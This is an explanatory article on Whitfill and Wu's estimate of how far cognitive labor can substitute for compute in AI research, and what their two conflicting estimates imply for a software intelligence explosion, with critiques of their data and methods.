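# Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how far labor can substitute for compute in AI research

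## Why does the substitutability of compute and labor matter to an intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. "Software" here means everything that goes into an AI system apart from the chips, such as the design of the neural network, the training method and the data. Researchers disagree about whether such an explosion could happen, and much of the disagreement concerns how easily AI companies could replace computing power ("compute") with cognitive labor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimate that compute and labor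 are strong substitutes in one version of their model and near-perfect complements in the other.

### The feedback loop

Improving AI software takes cognitive labor, which means choosing what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results. People used to do all of this work, and AI systems now do a growing share. If AI systems come to do all of it, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which find further gains.

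Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, an easy gain that can be made only once.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to compare the effects of a growing AI workforce and ideas that get harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. So after two months there are two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes them three months, and if the one after that needs 18, it takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second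 doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing at that slower rate, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this pattern would make the number of researchers infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

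Economists summarize this contest with the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Forethought estimated from the historical record that it is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

### The objection that experiments need compute

The objection starts from the fact that this record comes from years when computing power was growing very fast. Machine learning researchers find out what works by running experiments, which use research compute, as distinct from the compute that trains a company's main models or runs them for users. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips does not grow, so past some point an extra million AI researchers might just wait for the same machines. Making better use of each experiment helps for a while, but if later ideas take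 more experiments to find, progress slows again once experiments are as efficient as they can be.

There is some circumstantial evidence for this. In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett observed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that, among software fields with estimates, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three to four times a year. They concede that this cannot establish how far compute complements researchers' effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer form of the objection: much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger training scales. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have trouble finding more of these innovations.

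But Whitfill and Wu point out that more labor could mean better-chosen experiments, or small ones that stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of the returns to research from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 because of the objection, and the new range includes values on both sides of the dividing line. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far labor can substitute for compute, which economists have a standard way of expressing.

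### Elasticity and the ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute and the firm then uses two percent more compute per worker, σ is 2. Two inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

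To turn σ into a prediction about output, one needs a production function, a formula that converts inputs into output. The usual choice is the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", which has the same σ at every mix of inputs. With K for research compute and L for cognitive labor, it gives an amount of effective research effort F:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

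The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. The parameter ρ expresses σ on another scale, and some papers report ρ instead of σ. It is negative when compute and labor are complements and positive when they are substitutes. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Now fix compute at 1 and let labor grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term vanishes. What remains is γ^(1/ρ), a ceiling that no amount of labor can lift. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, reads this ceiling as a speed limit on AI software progress relative to today. With equal weights (γ = 0.5) the limit is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times at ρ = −0.4. The formula gives these speeds on the way there:

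| Labor, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

The columns hardly differ at ten times today's labor, but they differ by a factor of more than 40,000 at a million times. This makes it hard to learn σ from experience, because ordinary changes in staffing fall near the top of the table and an intelligence explosion would happen near the bottom.

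The ceiling is also sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. Raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 6.

### A number from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, people who wanted a value of σ for AI research had to use an estimate from another field. In Epoch AI's post, Erdil and Barnett wrote that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about", referring to the complementarity between experiments and insight in AI research. They instead used an estimate from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), which drew on data from individual factories and put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing as a whole at about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argued that an elasticity that low would make a software-only explosion fizzle before efficiency had improved even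 tenfold.

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43, which Davidson's Forethought note rounds to −0.4. Without the rounding, the speed limit is about 5 times today's pace. The journal version of the factory study, Oberfield and Raval (2021), reports a range of 0.5 to 0.7, so the borrowed figure of 0.7 is now at the top of its source's range. At 0.5, the limit would be only twice today's pace.

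Davidson doubted that any of this carries over to AI research. He noted that such studies often observe the ratio of labor to capital varying by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, which has no counterpart in a washing-machine factory. He thought ρ for AI research most likely lay between −0.2 and 0. He had no measurements, so he based this estimate on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning about what they could do with abundant labor.

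Tadepalli reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth use elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67, still based partly on economy-wide estimates for capital and labor. He uses 0.61 himself, but his σ describes substitution between research tasks, and his model leaves out experimental compute.

### From elasticity to explosion

A speed limit alone does not settle whether progress accelerates, because ideas may be getting harder to find at the same time. Whitfill and Wu put both into one equation. They write A for algorithm quality, how much a given amount of compute achieves, and let it grow at the rate

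dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The constant θ scales overall productivity. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is above 1, proportional improvements get easier as algorithms improve, and if it is below 1, they get harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is a discount for working in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research needs this discount and ordinary production does not. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing to knowledge.

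The discount affects the speed limits above, under which progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only 8-fold at any given level of algorithm quality.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies a company can run is proportional to A, because better algorithms let each copy run on less compute. They hold everything except A fixed, including research compute and the compute that runs the copies, because they are interested in the short run. Labor therefore grows in proportion to A, and the human contribution soon becomes negligible. The equation reduces to A growing at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. If that power is 1, growth is exponential. If it is higher, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in finite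 time.

The power depends on σ:

- **σ above 1:** an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. Labor can stand in for compute, so research effort eventually grows as fast as labor does, and only the parallel-work discount and the difficulty of new ideas hold it back.
- **σ equal to 1:** an explosion requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Fixed compute sets no ceiling, but it dilutes the contribution of labor, which counts only in proportion to its weight, 1 − γ.
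- **σ below 1:** an explosion requires φ > 1. Research effort runs into its ceiling and stops growing, so λ and the army of AI researchers drop out of the condition altogether.

The first condition restates the toy example's dividing line. When φ is below 1, it requires the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), to exceed 1. Central estimates of those returns in the literature Tadepalli collects run from about 0.8 for computer chess to 4 at the top of Eth and Davidson's range, so an explosion looks at least possible if σ is above 1. The last condition is much harder to believe. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu call "fairly implausible".

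The infinite growth in these models should not be taken literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth toward a vertical asymptote is harder to get than economics-style models imply, because the time for each pass through the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, separate acceleration from growth toward an asymptote and first ask whether acceleration can sustain itself. Their test is whether a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than one percent while outside inputs stay fixed.

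### One research process, three outcomes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, so ideas get harder to find, parallel work carries a substantial penalty, and compute and labor have equal weight. Suppose also that the first doubling of algorithm quality takes one month and that the process has settled into its long-run pattern.

| σ | Sum to compare with 1 | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
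| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| equal to 1 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.6 months |
| above 1 | 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 | 0.78 | 4.2 months |

With complements, the process fizzles, though it still produces a thousandfold improvement in about two years. In the Cobb–Douglas case, it barely explodes, taking about 29 months to reach infinity in the model. With substitutes, it gets there in under five months. The difficulty of finding ideas and the difficulty of coordination are the same across the rows.

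The conditions describe long-run growth, so growth can still accelerate for a while when σ is below 1. In this example, with equal starting weights and AI doing all the labor, growth at σ = 0.83 accelerates until labor has grown about fivefold, then slows. At the manufacturing figure of 0.7, it starts slowing after labor has little more than doubled. This fits Erdil and Barnett's claim that an explosion would fizzle out before a tenfold gain, but a higher φ or λ would delay the slowdown.

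## How did Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity, and what did they find?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their research spending between staff and computing power as the prices of the two changed. They first published the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in an attempt to replace the manufacturing figure in Davidson's Forethought note with one from AI research. They gave the post "medium" confidence because the data was patchy and involved a lot of guesswork. They posted a formal paper to the preprint server arXiv in July 2025 and revised it in August. They had hoped to add estimates of φ and λ by then, but left those to future work. Whitfill later argued with Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data.

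### From prices to a slope

An AI company decides many things at once, including how large a model to train, how much compute to set aside for users and how much research to do. Whitfill and Wu isolate one narrow decision. Once a company has settled on an amount of research effort, F̄, it wants the cheapest combination of research compute and staff that will deliver it. With r for the price of a unit of compute, w for the annual wage, K for research compute and H for the number of human staff, the company minimizes

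wH + rK, subject to F(K, H) = F̄

Whitfill and Wu use H in place of cognitive labor L because they assume that AI systems contributed nothing to AI research before 2025. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

At the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on staff. Otherwise the company could move a dollar from one to the other and get the same effort for less. So the wage divided by the price of compute must equal the effort added by one more worker divided by the effort added by one more unit of compute. With the CES function, that condition is

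w/r = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/H)^(1/σ)

Solving for K/H and taking logarithms gives the equation that they estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + σ ln(w/r)

This is a straight line whose intercept is the first term and whose slope is σ. One can therefore find σ by plotting the log of compute per worker against the log of the wage-to-compute price ratio.

The amount of effort F̄ drops out because, under constant returns to scale, the cheapest mix is the same for a large research program as for a small one. The method therefore needs no measure of how much research a company got done, which would be very hard to obtain. It also needs no values for φ and λ. But it does assume that companies chose the cheapest mix at the prices in the data.

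Here is an example with invented numbers. A company pays each researcher $200,000 a year and rents chips at $2 an hour. Each researcher uses 100,000 chip-hours a year, so the company spends equal amounts on labor and compute. Then the rental price falls to $1 while wages stay the same, which doubles w/r. What the company does next depends on σ:

| σ | Chip-hours per researcher | Compute spending per researcher | Labor's share of research spending |
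| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | $100,000 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 141,000 | $141,000 | 59% |
| 1 | 200,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 400,000 | $400,000 | 33% |

If chip-hours per researcher rose to 400,000, an economist would divide ln 4 by ln 2 and conclude that σ is 2. Labor's share of spending, in the last column, also distinguishes the cases. When compute gets cheaper, that share rises if the inputs are complements and falls if they are substitutes.

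### Counting frontier experiments

In the equation above, the compute that a researcher needs has nothing to do with the size of the company's models. That may be wrong. If an idea has to be tested on something close to the latest model, then each test takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, the frontier-experiments specification, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

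E = x × K/K_train

K_train is the company's training compute. If research compute and training compute are equal, the company can run one experiment at full scale. The factor x, which is at least 1, accounts for what the company can learn from smaller experiments. If results carry over reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't change E, because they make research compute and training compute more effective by the same proportion.

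The rest of the derivation is as before, with E in place of K. One frontier experiment costs r × K_train/x, so the company compares wages with that price instead of with r:

ln(E/H) = σ ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + σ ln[w × x/(r × K_train)]

Researchers do not observe E directly. Substituting its definition and moving training compute to the right-hand side gives an equation with the same left-hand side as the first one:

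ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_train

The factor x is now part of the constant, so its size does not affect the estimate of σ as long as it does not change over time. In practice, the second regression differs from the first only in having training compute as an additional explanatory variable, or "control". The model implies that the two slopes add up to 1, but Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the slope on w/r alone.

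At σ = 1, the training term is zero and the two equations are the same. At σ = 0, the price term is zero, and research compute per worker rises in proportion to training compute, because the company runs a fixed number of frontier experiments per researcher whatever they cost.

Suppose the company in the example also quadrupled its training compute in the year chip prices halved. Each frontier experiment then takes four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. Research compute per researcher also quadrupled, so the number of frontier experiments per researcher stayed the same. Since the ratio of experiments to labor did not change when the price of an experiment doubled, σ is 0. The same purchases gave a σ of 2 when the input was raw compute.

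### The data

The dataset covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. The forum post lists data for OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which would make 25 observations in all, so the paper's dataset seems to include two more. All prices are in 2023 dollars. AI companies publish little of the data the equations require, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece most of it together.

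**Staff.** Headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database with roughly one figure a year for each company. They include operations and product staff as well as researchers and engineers. This does not bias σ as long as researchers have stayed a constant share of the total.

Whitfill and Wu used Epoch AI's database of notable AI models to add up the training compute of all the models each company released in a year. If a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's figure.

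Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The fraction comes from press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending. According to Epoch AI, these reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research figure amortized over several years. Epoch AI's own guess is that OpenAI incurred about $2 billion in research compute expenses that year, which would make the fraction two thirds. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories. Using two thirds instead of one third would not change the estimate of σ, since a fixed multiple only moves the constant, but the estimate does depend on whether the fraction stayed the same.

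**Wages.** The best wage figures come from financial statements, which report total spending on staff. Whitfill and Wu divided this by headcount to get the average wage at DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it still reported as a nonprofit. For the rest, they estimated the salary of a mid-level research scientist from job postings, news reports and salary websites, including the Chinese recruitment site BOSS Zhipin. They used salary instead of total pay, assuming that salary is 40% of the total. As with research compute, the percentage does not affect σ if it has been constant.

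**Compute prices.** Whitfill and Wu used cloud rental rates for AI chips, again from Epoch AI. They matched each company with its cloud provider, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and with the chips it was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and H100 in 2024. They converted the hourly rate into a price per arithmetic operation, so a chip that does twice the work for the same rent has half the price. AI companies also buy many chips outright. Owning a chip should cost about as much as renting it in a competitive market. The chip market is not really competitive because Nvidia dominates it, but Epoch AI has found that the two ways of pricing give fairly similar results.

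### The two estimates

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations by ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. They gave each company its own constant, known as a firm fixed effect. This removes lasting differences between companies, such as in productivity, so they estimated σ from how each company's mix changed over time.

| | Compute specification | Frontier-experiments specification |
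| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by company | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, Monte Carlo | 0.66 | 0.42 |

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value by chance. The clustered standard error accounts for the relationship between a company's figures in different years, but treats the data as correct. For the Monte Carlo standard error, Whitfill and Wu ran the estimation many times, randomly resampling the companies and adding random noise to each variable, with more noise for those they judged less reliable. The forum post had the same estimates and clustered standard errors, but Monte Carlo standard errors of 0.68 and 0.30.

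Even with the larger standard errors, the compute estimate is about 2.4 standard errors above 1, the dividing line for an intelligence explosion, and the frontier-experiments estimate is about 2.6 standard errors below it.

A σ of −0.10 is impossible in this model. It would mean that a company runs fewer experiments per researcher when experiments get cheaper, which would not minimize its costs. The lowest possible value is 0, where the company uses the two inputs in fixed proportions regardless of price. But ordinary least squares doesn't force the fitted slope to be at least 0, so noisy data can push it below 0 if the true value is at or near 0. Because −0.10 is well within one standard error of 0, Whitfill and Wu interpret it as 0, which means the inputs are perfect complements. In that case, adding researchers without adding frontier experiments would produce no extra progress.

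### Other samples and methods

Whitfill and Wu then changed the sample and the method to see whether the estimates would hold up. One sample starts in 2020 to cover only the period after GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. Another leaves out 2024, in case AI had begun to help substantially with research by then. A third includes only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. The table gives clustered standard errors in parentheses and Monte Carlo standard errors in square brackets. The DeepMind sample has no clustered errors because it contains only one company.

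| Sample or method | Observations | σ, compute specification | σ, frontier-experiments specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) [0.66] | −0.10 (0.18) [0.42] |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) [0.63] | −0.77 (0.46) [0.57] |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) [0.45] | −0.13 (0.13) [0.42] |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) [0.81] | −0.01 (0.28) [0.42] |
| Adjusted compute cost | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) [0.12] | −0.13 (0.12) [0.16] |
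| Instrumented with local wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The frontier-experiments estimate is far below 1 in every row. The compute estimate is above 1 in every row except the one with an adjusted compute cost, where it is 0.89.

That adjustment appears to come from the discussion under the forum post. A reader suggested that better algorithms make experiments cheaper to run, just as they make AI researchers cheaper to run. If so, rental prices understate how fast research compute was getting cheaper, because each arithmetic operation also achieved more every year. The correct relative price would then be w divided by r/A, where A is algorithm quality. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this was a good point. They assumed that A doubles every eight months, a rate taken from an Epoch AI paper, and got the same 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate falls because the same growth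 in compute per worker is now a response to a much larger change in relative prices.

The last row addresses a different problem. If AI researchers became better at using compute, companies might pay them more and also give each of them more compute. Wages and compute per worker would then rise together, which would appear in the regression as substitution even if prices had no influence on the mix. Whitfill and Wu therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects the relative price but has no other connection to the company's choice of inputs. Their instrument is the general wage for skilled labor where the company is located, converted at current exchange rates. This wage affects what an AI company has to pay, and they argue that it is unlikely to affect AI research in any other way over a short period.

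The procedure first predicts each company's wage-to-compute price ratio from local wages, then estimates σ from the predicted part alone. Local wages predict the ratio very well in the compute specification, with an F-statistic of 125 (economists commonly want at least 10). In the frontier-experiments specification, where training compute accounts for much of the variation, the F-statistic is 9.9. The estimates of σ, 2.77 and 0.13 respectively, are close to the main ones, and the second is no longer negative.

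## Why do the two estimates disagree, and how far can either be trusted?

Both estimates come from the same shift in spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet its share of research spending grew in Whitfill and Wu's data. If compute and labor were complements, companies would have spent a smaller share on compute as it got cheaper, so the two are estimated to be substitutes in the compute specification. The frontier-experiments specification uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment instead, which rose because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies spent a larger share on experiments despite the higher price, so experiments and labor are estimated to be complements.

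### The same money, counted two ways

Both specifications start from the same spending on research compute, rK, but split it differently into price and quantity. The first counts K operations at a price of r, and the second counts E experiments at a price of r × K_train/x. Between any two dates, if compute gets cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments get more expensive relative to wages, a rising compute share of spending puts σ above 1 in the first specification and below 1 in the second. This rule isn't exact for noisy data from many years, but the trends in this dataset are strong.

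The invented company from the previous section can illustrate this. Chip prices halve, wages stay the same, and the company quadruples both its training compute and its research compute. The only thing left to vary is how many people it hires:

| Headcount | Compute spending relative to labor spending | σ, compute specification | σ, frontier-experiments specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unchanged | doubles | 2 | 0 |
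| up 41% | up 41% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| doubles | unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| quadruples | halves | 0 | 2 |

The specifications agree only if the spending shares stay put.

The two specifications are also extremes of a more general model. In the compute specification, the size of a useful experiment doesn't change as models grow, while in the other it grows in proportion to them. The truth could easily be in between. If the price of chips halved and the company's models quadrupled in size while useful experiments doubled, the cost of an experiment wouldn't change, and nobody could estimate σ from the company's response. For a company whose compute share rose, the estimate of σ would be above 1 if experiments grew by less than that and below 1 if they grew by more. So the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be, which spending data can't determine.

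### What the one-third assumption does

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout. This in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn in a footnote that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true fraction changed a lot. They do not work through the consequences, but these follow from their equations.

With K = K_train/3, the number of frontier experiments is

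E = x × K/K_train = x/3

This is the same number for every company and year. In the ratio of experiments to staff, only the staff can now change. Substituting it into the frontier-experiments equation and rearranging gives

ln H = constant + σ ln(r × K_train/w)

The term in brackets is proportional to the cost of a frontier training run, measured in annual wages. This reduces the model, which was meant to capture how companies trade experiments against staff, to a comparison between headcount and the cost of training runs. If headcount grew tenfold while a frontier run became 1,000 times more expensive relative to wages, σ would be 1/3. The headcounts also include product and operations staff, so a company that hired salespeople while its training runs got more expensive would seem to be replacing experiments with labor.

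The regression also estimates σ without forcing its two slopes to add up to 1, as the model requires. The paper reports only the slope on w/r, −0.10. If the slopes did add up to 1, the slope on training compute would be 1.10, and the equation would imply that headcount fell slightly as frontier runs became more expensive. These companies grew enormously in that time, so the slopes almost certainly do not add up to 1. A regression that forced them to would very probably give a positive σ. That could still mean strong complementarity (at σ = 1/3 and equal weights, unlimited labor would speed up research by only about 40%), but not the perfect complementarity that Whitfill and Wu infer. Whitfill has posted the main dataset online, so this would be easy to check.

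The close fit of the frontier-experiments equation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute is on both sides. Research compute is just training compute divided by three, so the equation partly predicts training compute from itself. This helps it account for 98% of the variation in research compute per worker, against 86% for the compute equation. Any error in the training figures is on both sides too, which pushes the slope on training compute toward 1 and leaves less variation for prices to explain.

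This can also affect the compute specification. Its dependent variable is really a third of training compute per employee, so a σ of 2.58 means training compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in w/r. Companies had reasons to train larger models that had nothing to do with saving on researchers, most obviously that larger models were better.

### Is one third the right ratio?

A reader of the forum post checked the implied amounts of research compute against press reports. Whitfill and Wu's method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for research over 2023 and 2024, which would cost around $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

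Whitfill replied that an undercount, like a wrong fraction, changes only the constant as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. But he agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates.

The ratio of one third comes from OpenAI's reported spending on research and training, but Whitfill and Wu applied it to the compute that went into models the companies released. Epoch AI combined the two budget lines, using its own higher figure for research, into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. It separately estimated that the final training runs for released models cost only about $500 million.

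Wu herself later extended the comparison to two Chinese companies that had disclosed their compute spending before listing on the stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the first three columns below, and the last follows from the third:

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | All other R&D compute, relative to final runs |
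| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times |

On this evidence, the ratio is far above one third. The last column overstates research compute, because "all other" includes generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. It also measures dollars, and experiments tend to get fewer operations per dollar than final runs. But for OpenAI, correcting for both problems would have to shrink the ratio about 28-fold to reach one third.

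A wrong ratio of R&D compute to final training compute biases σ only if the ratio drifts over time. No data series tracks it from 2014 to 2024, but evidence from the following year suggests that it can drift. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

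For the compute estimate of σ to fall from 2.58 to 1, true research compute would have had to shrink 38-fold relative to the measured amount for every tenfold rise in w/r, which seems unlikely. If research compute instead grew faster than training compute, the two estimates would move further apart, and the frontier-experiments estimate would fall further below zero. That would mean companies bought more experiments per researcher as experiments got more expensive, which would be a reason to doubt the specification.

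### Do the robustness checks agree?

One check in Whitfill and Wu's tables doesn't quite fit their statement that all the checks gave qualitatively similar results, with substitutes in one specification and complements in the other. When they adjusted the price of compute for better algorithms, the compute estimate fell to 0.89. This is on the complements side of 1 but within one standard error of it, so it looks most like the Cobb–Douglas case.

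However, the adjustment seems to contain a mistake. Better algorithms lower the price of effective compute, but they also increase the quantity of it that a company has. Algorithm quality therefore belongs on both sides:

ln(A × K/H) = constant + σ ln(A × w/r)

The equation in the forum discussion has A only on the right, and the paper also describes a change only to compute prices. Setting σ to 1 shows a problem. Spending shares are then fixed, so better algorithms should not change how much compute a company buys per worker, but in the forum's version they raise it.

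The published estimates allow a rough correction if we assume that algorithm quality (A), the price ratio (w/r) and compute per worker all grew at steady rates. The same data can then produce both 2.58 and 0.89 only if w/r grew about half as fast as A, and compute per worker about 1.4 times as fast as A. With A on both sides of the equation, σ is (1.4 + 1)/(0.5 + 1), or about 1.5 before rounding. So the check probably doesn't show complementarity, but it does make the inputs look much less substitutable than the main estimate does.

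The sample that starts in 2020 gives a similar estimate, 1.49, but its standard error is more than 0.6, so it can't rule out 1 or even the manufacturing figure of 0.7. That imprecision matters because AI research was closer to today's in 2020 than in 2014. A forum reader also noticed that research compute per employee had not risen that much since 2018, so the rise that drives both estimates may have happened mostly in the early years.

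The standard errors are clustered by company, which works well with dozens of companies but tends to produce errors that are too small with only four. A common partial remedy is to widen the 95% interval from about 2 standard errors on each side to about 3.2. The main compute estimate then has a range of 1.5 to 3.7, still above 1, while the range for the sample from 2020 is −0.7 to 3.6. The Monte Carlo errors also depend on resampling the same four companies, which can produce only 35 different combinations. Because DeepMind and OpenAI supply most of the observations, the estimates largely describe how those two companies changed over a decade.

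The instrumented regressions also add little. In the frontier-experiments version, local wages are a fairly weak instrument, which pulls the estimate toward the ordinary one, so the similarity between the two is not very reassuring. The instrument looks much stronger in the compute version, with an F-statistic of 125, but most of the change in w/r comes from cheaper chips, which local wages can't explain. Wages rose over the same years that chip prices fell, and that alone would make wages a good predictor of chip prices. Adding training compute, which also rose steadily, reduces the F-statistic to 9.88, as one would expect if the instrument's strength came mostly from a shared time trend.

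### Did companies choose the cheapest mix?

The method assumes that companies bought the cheapest combination of compute and staff. Thomas Kwa doubted this in a comment collected on the page *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*. He guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times from doubling its chips, which makes a percentage increase in researchers worth about 2.5 times as much as the same increase in chips. If Anthropic had bought the cheapest mix, it would therefore spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. Kwa put the actual ratio at about 0.28, about a ninth of that. He thought it more likely that one of the assumptions was wrong than that σ was as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58.

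The rule about proportions holds for any smooth production function, so the objection doesn't require the CES formula, but it does depend on Kwa's guesses about the value of extra researchers and chips. Whitfill answered with what he considered the best available data, a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That ratio of 0.7 would narrow the gap to about 3.6, but Epoch AI's guess of $2 billion for research compute would bring the gap back up to 7.

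Kwa suggested several reasons why companies might not use the cheapest mix of labor and compute. Some of their compute comes through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not be priced at market rates. The main burden of hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new people, which would affect fast-growing companies most. Companies might also buy chips because they bring in revenue, or stockpile them for when AI can do the research.

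Whitfill accepted the general point. Hiring very quickly has costs beyond wages, and chip buyers may get bulk discounts. If these effects changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. He thought controlling for the previous year's headcount might remove some of this bias, but the paper's regressions don't do so.

He also agreed with Kwa that σ may not be constant. If it falls over time, he wrote, an explosion could start and then die out once σ drops below 1. The estimates of 2.58 for the full sample and 1.49 from 2020 onward would fit a falling σ, though the difference between them is well within the noise.

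### Which version do Whitfill and Wu prefer?

In the forum post, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the compute specification were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change the slope on prices, but the slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. In a footnote, they called this logic "far from airtight", since adding a control can make things worse if both models are wrong. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but said the problems with the analysis kept them from changing their views by a huge amount.

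The paper still makes the argument about the control, but it no longer chooses between the two estimates. It notes that the compute specification has relatively better data, and says it is not obvious which version is correct. That seems the better position, because research compute is set at a third of training compute, which makes the added control nearly the same variable as the one it is supposed to help explain. The slope on prices could therefore have collapsed even if the compute specification were right.

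## Would complementarity stop a software intelligence explosion, and how does each side use the estimate?

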